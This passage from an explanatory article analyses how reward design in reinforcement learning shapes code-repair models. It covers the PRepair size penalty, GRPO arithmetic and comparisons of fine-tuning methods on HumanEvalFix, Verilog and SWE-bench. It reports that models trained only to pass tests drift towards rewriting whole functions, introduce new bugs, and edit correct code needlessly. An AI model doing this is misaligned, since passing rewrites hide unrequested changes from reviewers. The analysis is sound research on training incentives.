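The Python test was HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 short functions with bugs planted by hand. For Verilog, the researchers built their own test of 352 programs. They took correct code from the dataset that supplied the training tasks and prompted language models to add common errors, such as signals of the wrong width.

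As training went on, pass rates rose in both languages, and so did the edit cost (the line edit distance divided by the number of lines in the faulty program). The edit cost eventually passed 0.6, which in a ten-line program means six inserted, deleted or replaced lines.

### Counting passing repairs that are also small

An average edit cost can rise because of failed attempts, which nobody would merge anyway. Ke and colleagues therefore defined a score, fix_p@k, that counts only repairs that pass and are also small. Let *X* be the faulty program, *Y* the program after the reference patch, $Y'_i$ the model's attempt number *i*, and $D_{EC}$ the edit cost. An attempt counts if it passes all tests and

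$$\frac{D_{EC}(X, Y'_i)}{D_{EC}(X, Y)} \le p$$

The score then follows from the formula for pass@k, with *c* as the number of attempts that count.

Both edit costs are line distances divided by the length of the same faulty program, so the length cancels and the ratio compares only the numbers of changed lines. A repair can change at most as many lines as the reference patch when *p* = 1, and at most twice as many when *p* = 2. The one-token repair of `count_passes` has a ratio of 1, so it counts at both settings. The rewrite has a line distance of 5 and the reference patch has 1, so its ratio is 5 and it doesn't count at either setting.

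For single attempts, dividing fix_1@1 by pass@1 gives the share of passing repairs that are no larger than the reference patch. The last two columns of the table show this share; all figures are percentages.

| Model and language | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | fix_1@1 before | fix_1@1 after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.78 | 80.52 | 33.72 | 34.27 | 63 | 43 |
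| 7B, Python | 86.28 | 89.82 | 60.67 | 47.44 | 70 | 53 |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91 | 47.90 | 34.08 | 18.55 | 74 | 39 |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36 | 68.37 | 36.70 | 8.49 | 64 | 12 |

The share fell in all four runs, most steeply for the 7B model on Verilog. After training, about 65% of that model's passing repairs changed more than twice as many lines as the reference patch, up from 15%.

The effect was milder for the 3B model on Python. Its pass rate rose by almost 27 points while its fix_1@1 hardly changed, so it made about as many minimal fixes overall as before, and nearly all the additional passing repairs were larger. In the other three runs, minimal fixes became rarer, so training must have replaced some of them with larger edits or failures.

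On Verilog, the 7B model's pass@10 was 72.67% before training and 72.89% after, so it could solve about as many tasks as before and had mainly become more consistent at solving them. But the chance that ten attempts at a task would include a minimal fix (fix_1@10) fell from 54.31% to 10.21%.

The reward is the most likely cause of the fall. When Ke and colleagues added a size penalty to the reward and kept the data, settings and number of training steps the same, fix_1@1 rose in all four cases. So neither the planted bugs nor reinforcement learning itself can account for the fall. However, the paper doesn't give the spread across repeated runs, and small differences such as the 3B model's half-point rise on Python could be due to chance.

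### A rewrite that introduced a new bug

One of the Python test functions takes a number written as text and returns the nearest integer, rounding halves away from zero, so "14.5" should give 15 and "-14.5" should give −15. The faulty version rounds halves the wrong way, and fixing it requires changing two lines. The rest of the function strips trailing zeros and handles empty text.

The model trained on tests alone discarded all of this and wrote a new function that converts the text to a number and compares its fractional part with 0.5. The new function returns −14 for "-14.5" and stops with an error on empty text, for which the old one returned 0. The faulty program had most of the right logic, so a model that kept it would have needed to get only two lines right.

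### From Python to Verilog

Training on test results alone can lead a model to make larger edits even when it doesn't pass more tests. Ke and colleagues took a model trained only on Python, whose starting scores are within half a point of the 7B model's, and tested it on Verilog. Its pass@1 fell from 57.12% to 48.81% and its fix_1@1 from 36.38% to 10.88%, so the share of passing repairs no larger than the reference patch fell from 64% to 22%. The model seems to have learned a general habit of rewriting from the Python problems and carried it over to Verilog, where it didn't help.

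The growth in edit size also shows up in a measurement that needs no reference patch. Some software speeds up code editing by proposing the next stretch of the faulty program as the model's next output. The model checks several proposed tokens at once and accepts those that match what it would have generated, so it runs faster when it copies more. On Verilog, the model accepted 49.8% of the proposed tokens before tests-only training and 26.0% after, and its speed fell from 24.3 to 15.9 tokens per second. On Python, the acceptance rate fell from 57.7% to 47.9%, and speed fell much less.

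### A run without a usable baseline

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a tests-only reward, on programs with one to ten planted bugs each. On 400 test programs with kinds of bugs absent from training, the model had a pass@1 of 0.735 and an average excess edit distance of 0.189. Adding a size penalty to the reward reduced the excess to 0.050. This confirms that the reward affects edit size, but determining whether the tests-only reward made edits larger would require the untrained model's score on the same test.

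The appendix gives an untrained score, with a pass@1 of 0.745 and an excess of 0.089, but it comes from a different test than the 0.189 does, so the roughly twofold difference in excess may not come from training. The appendix test uses other programs with exactly one bug in each, and the excess on it tends to be lower. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with the size penalty all had a higher excess on the main test, by factors of roughly 1.8 to 7.

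Another of their experiments gives a better estimate of the untrained model's excess. The researchers applied the size penalty while training only a very small set of added weights, which limits how much the model can change. The version with the fewest added weights ended with an excess of 0.166 on the main test. Since the penalty encourages smaller edits, the untrained model's excess was probably at least 0.166. The tests-only run may therefore have increased the excess only slightly, or not at all.

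### Why edits can grow when size earns nothing

Rewarding a model only for passing tests can make large edits more common if large edits pass more often than small ones. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose a model patches the faulty line in 70% of its attempts, and half of these pass. In the other 30% it rewrites the function, and 80% of these pass. The average reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. Patching earns 0.5 on average, which is 0.09 below the mean, and rewriting earns 0.8, which is 0.21 above it. GRPO therefore shifts the model towards rewriting. If the two pass rates stay the same, the gap between them never closes:

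| Share of attempts that rewrite | Average reward | Patching, relative to average | Rewriting, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 | −0.09 | +0.21 |
| 50% | 0.65 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 90% | 0.77 | −0.27 | +0.03 |

Between the first row and the last, the pass rate rises from 59% to 77%, while the share of passing repairs that are patches falls from 59% to about 6%. The 7B model on Verilog changed in much the same way, though no one has measured how often its patches and rewrites passed.

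The model drifts towards rewrites only if they pass more often than patches. If both pass equally often, training favours neither, and if patches pass more often, it favours patches. Training can also make the model better at patching, and once patches in the example pass 80% of the time, training no longer favours rewrites. Problems on which every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, have no effect either way.

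On problems like those of Ke and colleagues, small models could plausibly pass the tests more often by rewriting the code than by making small edits. The prompt includes a full description of the problem, so a model that can't find the bug can ignore the faulty code and solve the problem from scratch. That is harder in a large project, where no short description covers everything the code has to do.

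Asking for the whole function may further encourage rewriting, because a rewrite then takes little or no more output than a small fix. GRPO reinforces every token of a passing answer equally, so it makes incidental changes, such as a renamed variable, more likely along with the fix. An answer that returns the faulty code unchanged always fails, so training on it discourages copying. Passing local fixes have the opposite effect, because most of their tokens are copied. None of the studies trained the same model with both output formats, so the effect of the format remains a conjecture.

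### Mixed results on newer models

In *PreciseCoder* (October 2026), Zhan, Chai and colleagues reported tests-only GRPO runs on newer and larger Alibaba models, Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen3.6 with 27 billion. They trained on 5,274 programs with single-line bugs from the line-by-line precision benchmark described in the previous section, which some of them had helped build, and tested on 1,205 others. The two sets shared no underlying problems. Unlike Ke and colleagues, they used a prompt that asked for minimal edits.

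| Model | Passes all tests (%) | Lines edited | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 36.5 | 15.3 | 35.8 | 48.5 |
| 4B, tests-only | 55.1 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 60.1 |
| 9B, untrained | 41.2 | 13.7 | 43.9 | 53.1 |
| 9B, tests-only | 63.9 | 11.9 | 41.7 | 68.4 |
| 27B, untrained | 72.9 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 74.1 |
| 27B, tests-only | 76.3 | 7.9 | 43.2 | 71.0 |

The 4B and 9B models edited fewer lines after training, and the 27B model edited slightly more. Precision, the share of edited lines that were needed, fell for all three models.

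The line counts appear to include failed attempts. An untrained small model fails most of the time, so if many of its failures are long rewrites, passing more often will lower the average even if its successful repairs get no shorter. Looking mainly at successful repairs gives a different result. Precision counts an edit that doesn't fix its bug as zero, so dividing precision by recall estimates the share of edited lines that were needed, for the bugs the model fixed. After training, that share fell from 74% to 50% for the 4B model, from 83% to 61% for 9B and from 67% to 61% for 27B. The estimate is rough because some programs contain several bugs, but it agrees with what Ke and colleagues found for passing repairs.

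After training, the 27B model's recall fell while its pass rate rose, and it passed more programs than would be possible at that recall if the scoring were perfect. GPT-5.1-Codex had the same mismatch in the earlier benchmark, so part of the 27B model's fall in precision may come from heavy rewrites that the scoring software couldn't match to the bugs.

Zhan and colleagues also tracked the size of the 4B model's edits during training. At first, the average edit size rose and fell with the pass rate. Once the pass rate began to level off, the average on the training programs grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines, with little improvement in correctness. The run may have had other problems, because the trained 4B model also lost 21 points on CruxEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, while the 9B model gained two.

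Before training, the researchers measured how edit size relates to passing, using 16 attempts per problem. Smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, with correlations of 0.13 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. By the same reasoning as in the invented example, a tests-only reward should then make edits a little smaller, at least at first. That would fit the lower line counts after training for both models. It doesn't explain why the 4B model's edits later grew, unless rewrites began to pass more often as the model changed.

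Tests-only training did little to reduce over-editing, but the paper's results don't support its claim that tests-only rewards are the root cause. Before this training, the models already edited between 7 and 15 lines to fix single-line bugs. When the researchers added credit for editing only the lines that a fix needs, all three models edited about three lines per program, with pass rates close to those of tests-only training or higher.

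### Changing code that has no bug

When a program is already correct, the right answer is to return it unchanged. Zhan and colleagues gave their models 1,512 correct programs and asked them to fix each one. After tests-only training, the share of programs returned unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for the 4B model, from 36.6% to 30.7% for the 9B model, and from 31.1% to 26.9% for the 27B model.

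The models reasoned in writing before answering, up to a length limit. When the tests-only 9B model finished reasoning before the limit, it had nearly always decided on something to fix, and it left only 1% of the correct programs unchanged, compared with 18% for the untrained version.

Although the trained models made needless edits more often, the share of correct programs they broke fell at every model size, for example from 18.7% to 11.4% at 9B.

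The training data probably contributed as much to the large edits as the reward did. Every training program had a bug, so returning the code unchanged never earned anything. The researchers tested this by adding 1,055 correct programs to the training set and rewarding the model on them for passing the tests and changing few lines. The faulty programs kept the tests-only reward. The 4B model then left 73.7% of correct programs unchanged. Its edits to faulty programs averaged 3.8 lines, compared with 13.8 after ordinary tests-only training, but it fixed fewer of them (50.6% compared with 55.1%). The 9B model showed the same trade-off, with a smaller drop in pass rate.

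A model can learn to make small repairs even when the reward for those repairs depends only on tests. But the reward for the added programs included a size penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect correct programs would have under a pure tests-only reward.

### Patches to real projects

Tests-only training doesn't always enlarge patches in real projects. Zhan and colleagues ran their trained models on SWE-bench Verified through SWE-agent, a program that lets a model browse and edit a project step by step. On the issues it resolved, the untrained 27B model changed an average of 62% more lines than the developers did. After tests-only training, this excess fell to 47%, and the share of issues resolved rose from 67.9% to 69.5%.

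This is one of the few cases where a tests-only reward came with smaller edits. It fits the idea that models rewrite less when they don't have to write out the whole file, but there are other possible explanations: the two versions resolved different sets of issues, and a model may remember some of the developers' fixes on this benchmark. The training used short programs and no agent, so the result is weak evidence about how training an agent on test results inside large projects affects edit size.

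Training on test results alone made the model's patches smaller, but it didn't make the model less likely to break working code. When the researchers applied the developer's fix before the agent started, leaving it nothing to repair, the untrained 27B model broke 11.0% of the projects and the version trained only on test results broke 13.1%.

### Fine-tuning on passing answers

Rejection-sampled fine-tuning can also select answers by test results alone. If a model's rewrites pass more often than its patches, rewrites will make up a larger share of the kept answers than of the model's original output. Training on the kept answers should then make the model rewrite more often, as with GRPO.

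Zhan and colleagues found that rejection-sampled fine-tuning made edits smaller. The 4B model went from 15.3 to 10.2 edited lines and the 9B model from 13.7 to 7.2, while both passed more tests and became more precise. But they take the method from Zhu and colleagues, who keep only the three smallest passing repairs for each program. If Zhan and colleagues used the same filter, its preference for small repairs could explain why the edits shrank. Measuring the effect of test results alone would require keeping passing repairs regardless of size.

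## PRepair: a size penalty that applies once most attempts pass

To stop edits from growing during training, Ke and colleagues changed the reward so that a large repair receives a slightly lower reward than a small one. They call the full method PRepair. Only the reward differs from the tests-only runs.

### How the reward works

The model again writes eight repairs for each faulty program. A repair that fails its tests gets 0. If the share of passing repairs is below a threshold α, every passing repair gets 1, as under a tests-only reward. If the share reaches α, each passing repair *i* gets

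$$R_i = 1 - \beta\,\sigma(z_i), \qquad z_i = \frac{D_i - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}$$

Here $D_i$ is the repair's edit cost. The mean and standard deviation cover only the passing repairs in the group, so $z_i$ is positive for a repair larger than the average passing one and negative for a smaller one. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.27 for −1, 0.5 for 0 and 0.73 for +1. The coefficient β sets the maximum penalty.

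In the main Python run of the 7B model, α was 0.8 and β was 0.05. With eight attempts, at least seven must pass before the penalty applies, because six out of eight is only 0.75. Even then, a huge rewrite scores above 0.95.

Returning the faulty code unchanged still earns 0, so the penalty gives the model no reason to under-edit. The reward needs only the faulty program and its tests, not a reference patch, so it can only compare a repair's size with that of the model's other attempts. If all eight attempts are rewrites of the same size, they all earn the same reward and training doesn't discourage them.

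The formula has a precedent in research on reasoning. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) subtracted the same kind of penalty from the reward for correct answers to mathematics problems, but used the length of the answer instead of the edit cost.

### Why a penalty below 0.05 can work

Ke and colleagues use the standard form of GRPO, in which dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small reward differences when every repair passes. A loss of a few hundredths of a point can therefore matter, even though passing earns a full point.

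Take the two repairs of `count_passes`. The one-token repair has an edit cost of 1/6 and the rewrite 5/6. Suppose the model writes four of each and all eight pass:

| Repair | $z$ | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token repair (4 times) | −1 | 0.05 × 0.27 = 0.013 | 0.987 | +1 |
| Rewrite (4 times) | +1 | 0.05 × 0.73 = 0.037 | 0.963 | −1 |

The rewards differ by only 0.023, but dividing by their standard deviation of 0.012 stretches the difference to 2.

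Now suppose one of the rewrites contains a mistake and fails. Seven of eight repairs still pass, so the penalty still applies:

| Repair | $z$ | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token repair (4 times) | −0.87 | 0.015 | 0.985 | +0.41 |
| Passing rewrite (3 times) | +1.15 | 0.038 | 0.962 | +0.34 |
| Failed rewrite (once) | none | none | 0 | −2.64 |

The single 0 raises the standard deviation to 0.32. The one-token repair is now only 0.07 ahead of a passing rewrite, while both are about 3 ahead of the failure. Training therefore mainly rewards correctness until the model solves a problem on every attempt, after which it mainly rewards smaller edits.

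Without the division by the standard deviation, a penalty this small would barely affect training. The advantages in the first group would be +0.012 and −0.012, compared with −0.85 for the failure in the second group. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for verl, the software that Ke and colleagues trained with, describes a setting that turns the division off.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that β has no effect when every repair passes. Doubling β doubles both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Arora and Zanette don't divide by the standard deviation, and they can use their coefficient to choose how much shorter the answers become.

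Experiments on answer length show a similar insensitivity to the penalty's strength. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared Arora and Zanette's penalty at two strengths with ordinary GRPO. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, answers averaged 5,788 tokens without a penalty and 1,349 with a coefficient of 0.01. Raising the coefficient 20-fold, to 0.2, shortened them only slightly more, to 1,265. But even a small penalty can substantially reduce accuracy, which fell from 87.2% without a penalty to 76.0% with the smaller coefficient and 60.5% with the larger one.

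That harm may be specific to reasoning, where a shorter answer leaves out steps the model needs. In code repair, a smaller edit means copying more of the original program, which doesn't remove any of the model's reasoning.

### When small differences count too much

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate differences that don't matter. Suppose all eight repairs pass, seven of them change one line, and the eighth changes two. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a failed repair gets under a tests-only reward when the other seven pass. Training then discourages the two-line repair as strongly as a failed one, even if the extra line is a useful safeguard.

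This can't happen with a tests-only reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training models to recommend products and other items, proves that with eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, the effect of the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51, because the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 in any group with both passes and failures. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation can be far smaller. One run with fractional rewards diverged, but another, which used a different model and a control on length, trained normally.

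*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when a second model scored the answers and its scores were noisy. Edit cost doesn't have this noise, since counting the same changed lines twice gives the same number, but it only roughly indicates whether those lines were necessary. Ke and colleagues didn't test their penalty without the division.

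### Results on Python and Verilog

Ke and colleagues compared a model trained with the new reward against three baselines: the untrained model, the untrained model with a request to "make minimal changes to the buggy code", and a model trained with tests-only GRPO. The score fix_1@1 is the share of single attempts that pass and change no more lines than the reference patch. All figures are percentages, with pass@1 first and fix_1@1 second.

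| Model and language | Untrained | Asked for minimal changes | Tests-only GRPO | PRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.78 / 33.72 | 50.91 / 32.13 | 80.52 / 34.27 | 79.05 / 67.96 |
| 7B, Python | 86.28 / 60.67 | 87.23 / 66.52 | 89.82 / 47.44 | 91.19 / 81.62 |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91 / 34.08 | 44.53 / 34.20 | 47.90 / 18.55 | 52.64 / 37.40 |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36 / 36.70 | 57.07 / 38.00 | 68.37 / 8.49 | 68.66 / 68.11 |

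The size penalty had its largest effect on the 7B model's Verilog repairs. The pass rate was almost the same as after tests-only training, but the share of passing repairs that were as small as the reference patch rose from one in eight to 99%.

PRepair's weakest result was with the 3B model on Verilog. Its fix_1@1 rose only three points over the untrained model, and that gain came from passing more often. Among its passing repairs, the share no larger than the reference patch fell from 74% to 71%, though tests-only training had cut it to 39%. One possible reason, given the arithmetic above, is that a model that passes about half the time rarely gets all eight attempts right, so the penalty rarely has much effect.

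Pass@1 was higher with the size penalty than with tests-only training in three of the four runs, by 4.74 points for the 3B model on Verilog and by much less in both 7B runs. For the 3B model on Python, it was 1.47 points lower, or about 48 fewer passes in 3,280 attempts. Ke and colleagues argue that the model repairs more accurately because it learns to find the bug. The gains are too small and uneven to establish that, but the results do rule out a large drop in correctness for single attempts.

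PRepair training lowered the 3B model's chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) on Python from 86.48% to 81.09%, while tests-only training raised it to 88.43%. The PRepair-trained model's pass@10 was only two points above its pass@1, so it mostly solved a problem every time or not at all. A penalty that pushes every attempt towards the same smallest edit could have this effect. But the same model's pass@10 on Verilog rose by six points, and the 7B model's hardly changed in either language. Someone who samples several repairs and keeps the first one that passes could still be worse off with the trained 3B model on Python.

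### Asking compared with training

Asking for minimal changes did little for the 3B model and helped the 7B model somewhat, mostly on Python. Ke and colleagues also tried the same request on the commercial models GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Python, it raised fix_1@1 from 52.20% to 62.56% for GPT-4 and from 44.88% to 63.78% for Gemini, and both models passed slightly more often.

The results on Verilog were less predictable. Both models' fix_1@1 rose, from 2.30% to 22.13% for GPT-4 and from 19.06% to 42.33% for Gemini, but pass@1 fell by more than 13 points for GPT-4 and rose by 11 points for Gemini. The trained 7B model had a higher fix_1@1 than GPT-4 and Gemini in both languages.

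Ke and colleagues conclude that training is necessary. That is a fair conclusion for small models, but both commercial models are old. Zhu and colleagues later found that a similar request led every model they tested to make smaller edits, and that pass rates usually rose. The experiments on PRepair don't show how much training would add to a current model that already follows the request well.

### What the threshold adds

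Ke and colleagues varied α and β for the 7B model on Python. With α at 0, the penalty applies to every passing repair. With α at 1.1, it never applies because a pass rate can't exceed 1, so the reward depends only on tests.

| α | β | pass@1 | pass@5 | fix_1@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.73 | 92.66 | 81.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06 | 85.36 | 80.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19 | 92.90 | 81.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78 | 91.22 | 77.93 |
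| 1.1 | none | 89.82 | 91.70 | 47.44 |

Removing the threshold made almost no difference. Pass@1 fell by 0.46 points, or about 15 attempts out of 3,280, and fix_1@1 rose slightly. Ke and colleagues warn that too low a threshold makes the model neglect correctness, but the first row doesn't support this.

This is because of how GRPO computes advantages. When some repairs in a group fail, a penalty this small barely changes the advantages, so it hardly matters whether the threshold turns the penalty off. Nearly all the incentive to make small edits comes from groups in which every repair passes, and those groups meet any threshold up to 1.

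The threshold matters more when the penalty is larger, because a large penalty can cancel the credit for passing. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with six answers to a mathematics problem, three of them correct. A length penalty reduces the rewards of the correct answers from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The average reward over all six is then about 0.26, which is more than the longest correct answer receives. That answer's advantage drops from +1 to −0.17, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct.

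With β at 0.05, a passing repair always scores above the average in a group of eight that includes a failure, because the repair scores above 0.95 and the average is at most 0.875. With β at 0.25, a passing repair can score below the average. If six small repairs and one rewrite pass and one repair fails, the rewrite scores 0.770 and the average is 0.771, so the rewrite gets no credit for passing. This may partly explain why the run with α at 0.8 and β at 0.25 passed less often.

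The run with α at 0.5 and β at 0.2 did worse still. Its pass@1 of 85.06% was below the untrained model's, and allowing five attempts barely raised the pass rate. It had a lower threshold and a slightly smaller penalty than the run with β at 0.25, so the lower threshold is the likelier cause of the extra loss. But a single run with both settings changed is weak evidence. The obvious missing test is a penalty of 0.2 or 0.25 with no threshold.

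Dai, Liu and Si (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning length in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with the same penalty formula and a coefficient of 0.2. When they applied the penalty to every group, accuracy began to fall after about 40 training steps. By the end, answers were a tenth of their original length, and average accuracy over five benchmarks had dropped from 81.9% to 68.5%. When they applied the penalty only to the fifth of groups with the highest share of correct answers, length fell by about half and accuracy rose to 83.4%.

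Their rule is stricter than PRepair's threshold, though, because it always limits the penalty to a fifth of the groups, even if the model solves most problems every time. PRepair applies the penalty to every group in which all repairs pass, so more groups are penalized as the model improves.

### Repairing the rounding function

On the earlier rounding example, where the model trained on tests alone wrote a new function with new bugs, the model trained with the size penalty only swapped two function calls:

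```diff
         if num > 0:
-            res = floor(num)
+            res = ceil(num)
         else:
-            res = ceil(num)
+            res = floor(num)
```

It kept the code that strips trailing zeros and handles empty text, so "-14.5" gives −15 and empty text still gives 0.

Ke and colleagues also compared the two models' attention on this example, meaning how strongly each word a model writes draws on each word of the prompt. The model trained with the size penalty put more weight on the faulty lines, which the researchers take as a sign that it had located the bug. But this is only one example, and a model that copies most of a program has to draw on the original lines anyway.

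### From one language to the other

Learning to make small edits in one language carried over to another. Ke and colleagues tested Python-trained models on Verilog bugs and Verilog-trained models on Python bugs. With the size penalty, pass@1 in the other language stayed about level during training, while fix_1@1 rose clearly. Training on Python with a reward based only on tests lowered both scores on Verilog.

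The PRepair paper concludes that the penalty teaches the model to reuse correct code and locate errors in general. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to copy most of a program, which is useful in any language and requires no knowledge of Verilog. It could transfer this habit without getting any better at finding Verilog bugs. Pass rates stayed level, which fits this explanation, since better debugging should also have produced more passing repairs.

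### Faster decoding

Small edits also make repairs faster to generate when software proposes stretches of the faulty program as the model's next output. Each step keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one that differs from what the model would have generated.

If the software proposes *K* tokens and the model accepts each with probability *R*, the expected number of tokens per step is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots + R^K = \frac{1 - R^{K+1}}{1 - R}$$

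Each step produces at least one token, because the model supplies its own where it rejects a proposal. Ke and colleagues approximate *R* as 1 minus the edit cost, assuming the model accepts tokens in unchanged lines and rejects those in changed lines. With five proposed tokens, an edit cost of 0.5 gives about 2 tokens per step, and 0.1 gives 4.7.

| Language and training | Share of proposed tokens accepted | Tokens per second |
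|---|---|---|
| Verilog, untrained | 49.8% | 24.3 |
| Verilog, tests-only | 26.0% | 15.9 |
| Verilog, PRepair | 60.1% | 28.2 |
| Python, untrained | 57.7% | 29.7 |
| Python, tests-only | 47.9% | 28.2 |
| Python, PRepair | 67.7% | 31.5 |

On Verilog, PRepair made the model about 16% faster than it was before training and 77% faster than the tests-only model. On Python, it made the model 6% faster than before training. The formula predicts the Verilog changes fairly well but overstates those on Python. With five proposed tokens, it predicts that the rise in acceptance on Python would make the model more than 20% faster.

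### Limits of the method

Ke and colleagues found no setting of α and β that suits every dataset, because the best values depend on how hard the problems are. They leave automatic tuning to later work. The exact value of β may matter less than they suggest, as long as it stays small, because it has no effect when every repair passes. The difficulty of the problems probably matters more. If the model rarely gets all eight repairs right, a small penalty has little effect, and a larger one starts to compete with correctness.

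The experiments cover only function-level repair by two small models that write the repaired function directly, without long reasoning first. *Refine After Generation* (2026) reports that all four repair systems tested resolved fewer issues when they used PRepair to write project-level patches.

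## Four ways of teaching small edits, compared on one model

Ke and colleagues varied the reward and kept the training method fixed, whereas Zhu and colleagues mostly varied the method. They taught one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to make small edits in four ways: supervised fine-tuning, rejection-sampled fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of working repairs and small edits, and it was the only method that left the model's general coding ability intact. It is less certain why reinforcement learning did best.

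### What each method trains on

All four methods started from the same 4,141 faulty programs. The researchers took correct solutions from DeepCoder, a public set of programming problems, and planted between one and ten bugs in each, using the same 14 kinds of change as in their benchmark. They kept a program only if it then failed its tests. The methods differ in what the model gets to see for each program:

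| Method | Training material for each faulty program |
|---|---|
| SFT | One answer, the program with the planted bugs reversed |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | The three passing repairs closest to the reference patch, out of eight candidates |
| DPO | One pair of passing candidates, with the smallest edit preferred to the largest |
| Reinforcement learning | 16 repairs that the model writes during training, each with a score |

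For `count_passes`, SFT would train on the function with `>=` in place of `>`. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning would train on the same one-token repair if it was among the candidates, and otherwise on the passing rewrite with the smallest edit. Both answers in a DPO pair pass, so reinforcement learning is the only one of the four methods that trains on failing answers.

The researchers then tested each model on 400 programs with familiar kinds of bug and 400 with unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar bugs came from 20 other kinds of change, such as swapping `break` and `continue`, replacing `any` with `all`, or changing the separator that joins pieces of text. A few of these overlap with the changes used in training. Swapping `min` and `max` is on both lists, and shifting the end of `range(len(x))` by one is a special case of a training change.

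### A reward that can rank a working repair below a failed one

The reward for a repair *M* is

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e(M) & \text{if } M \text{ passes all tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails or isn't valid code} \end{cases}$$

where *e*(*M*) is the excess edit distance. A passing repair with no excess earns 0.1. It scores below a failed one when

$$0.1 - e(M) < -0.2, \quad \text{that is, when } e(M) > 0.3$$

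GPT-5.5 with reasoning had an average excess of 0.299 on the benchmark, so its passing repairs would receive an average reward of −0.199, almost the same as failed repairs.

The full rewrite of `count_passes` is well past this point. Here are the four answers from the earlier example of a GRPO group:

| Answer | Tests | Excess | Reward | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes `>` to `>=` | pass | 0 | 0.10 | +0.32 |
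| Rewrites the body | pass | 0.67 | −0.57 | −0.35 |
| Changes `>` to `<` | fail | n/a | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| Returns the code unchanged | fail | n/a | −0.20 | +0.02 |

The rewrite drags the average down so far that both failures end up slightly above it. Training on this group would make the model a little more likely to return the faulty code unchanged. (The last column shows plain differences because Zhu and colleagues describe subtracting the group's average and say nothing of dividing by the standard deviation.)

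Unlike PRepair's reward, this one needs a reference patch. The distance between that patch and the faulty program is the same for every repair of the program, so subtracting it can't change which of two passing repairs scores higher. It only raises the raw distance at which a passing repair scores below a failed one, from 0.3 to 0.36 for `count_passes`.

### Is the break-even point desirable?

A team with good tests but too little time for review might well prefer a failed repair to a rewrite that passes the tests. The failed repair is easy to notice because a test fails, and nobody merges the change. The passing rewrite goes to a reviewer, who may miss that the code now writes a different file format or skips missing values.

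The reward also counters the drift towards rewriting under a tests-only reward. Suppose the model's attempts of some kind pass with probability *q* and have an excess of *e* when they pass. Their average reward is then

$$-0.2 + q\,(0.3 - e)$$

In the earlier invented example, patches passed half the time and rewrites 80% of the time, so a tests-only reward favoured rewriting. With this reward, patches with no excess earn −0.05 on average. Rewrites earn more only if their excess is below about 0.11, which is so small that they would barely count as rewrites.

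The same formula shows a problem with the break-even point. Once *e* is above 0.3, the term in brackets is negative, so rewrites that pass more often get a *lower* reward. A model that has already replaced most of a function would score higher if it also broke the function. Some large repairs are also legitimate. The annotator who examined 100 high-excess repairs judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes. And if a model can solve a problem only by rewriting the code, this reward trains it to fail that problem.

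How much this matters depends on how often the model's excess passes the break-even point. Zhu and colleagues' untrained 4B model had an average excess of 0.089 on programs with a single bug, so most of its passing repairs probably scored well above a failure. The problem would be more serious for a model that rewrites as heavily as GPT-5.4. Setting the reward for a failure to −1 would remove the break-even point, because the excess can't exceed 1 and a passing repair would never score below −0.9. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this change.

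### Results on familiar and unfamiliar bugs

The table gives the results on both tests. The last column is the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, where the model writes solutions to contest problems from scratch. The untrained model solves 32.6%.

| Method | pass@1, familiar | pass@1, unfamiliar | Excess, familiar | Excess, unfamiliar | Added complexity, familiar | Added complexity, unfamiliar | LiveCodeBench (change) |
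|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.932 | 0.458 | 0.002 | −0.008 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 17.7% (−14.9) |
| Rejection-sampled | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.435 | 0.501 | 25.7% (−6.9) |
| DPO | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.021 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.348 | 28.0% (−4.6) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.185 | 33.2% (+0.6) |

After reinforcement learning, the model's passing repairs of unfamiliar bugs changed 0.6 more lines of code than the reference patches. The excess was 1.3 lines after DPO and 1.7 after rejection-sampled fine-tuning. The methods ranked in the same order when the edits were measured by comparing syntax trees, which ignores most surface differences.

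Zhu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on larger Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters. The excess fell steadily during training at every size, and pass rates stayed level or rose.

### Why the tiny edits after SFT are no success

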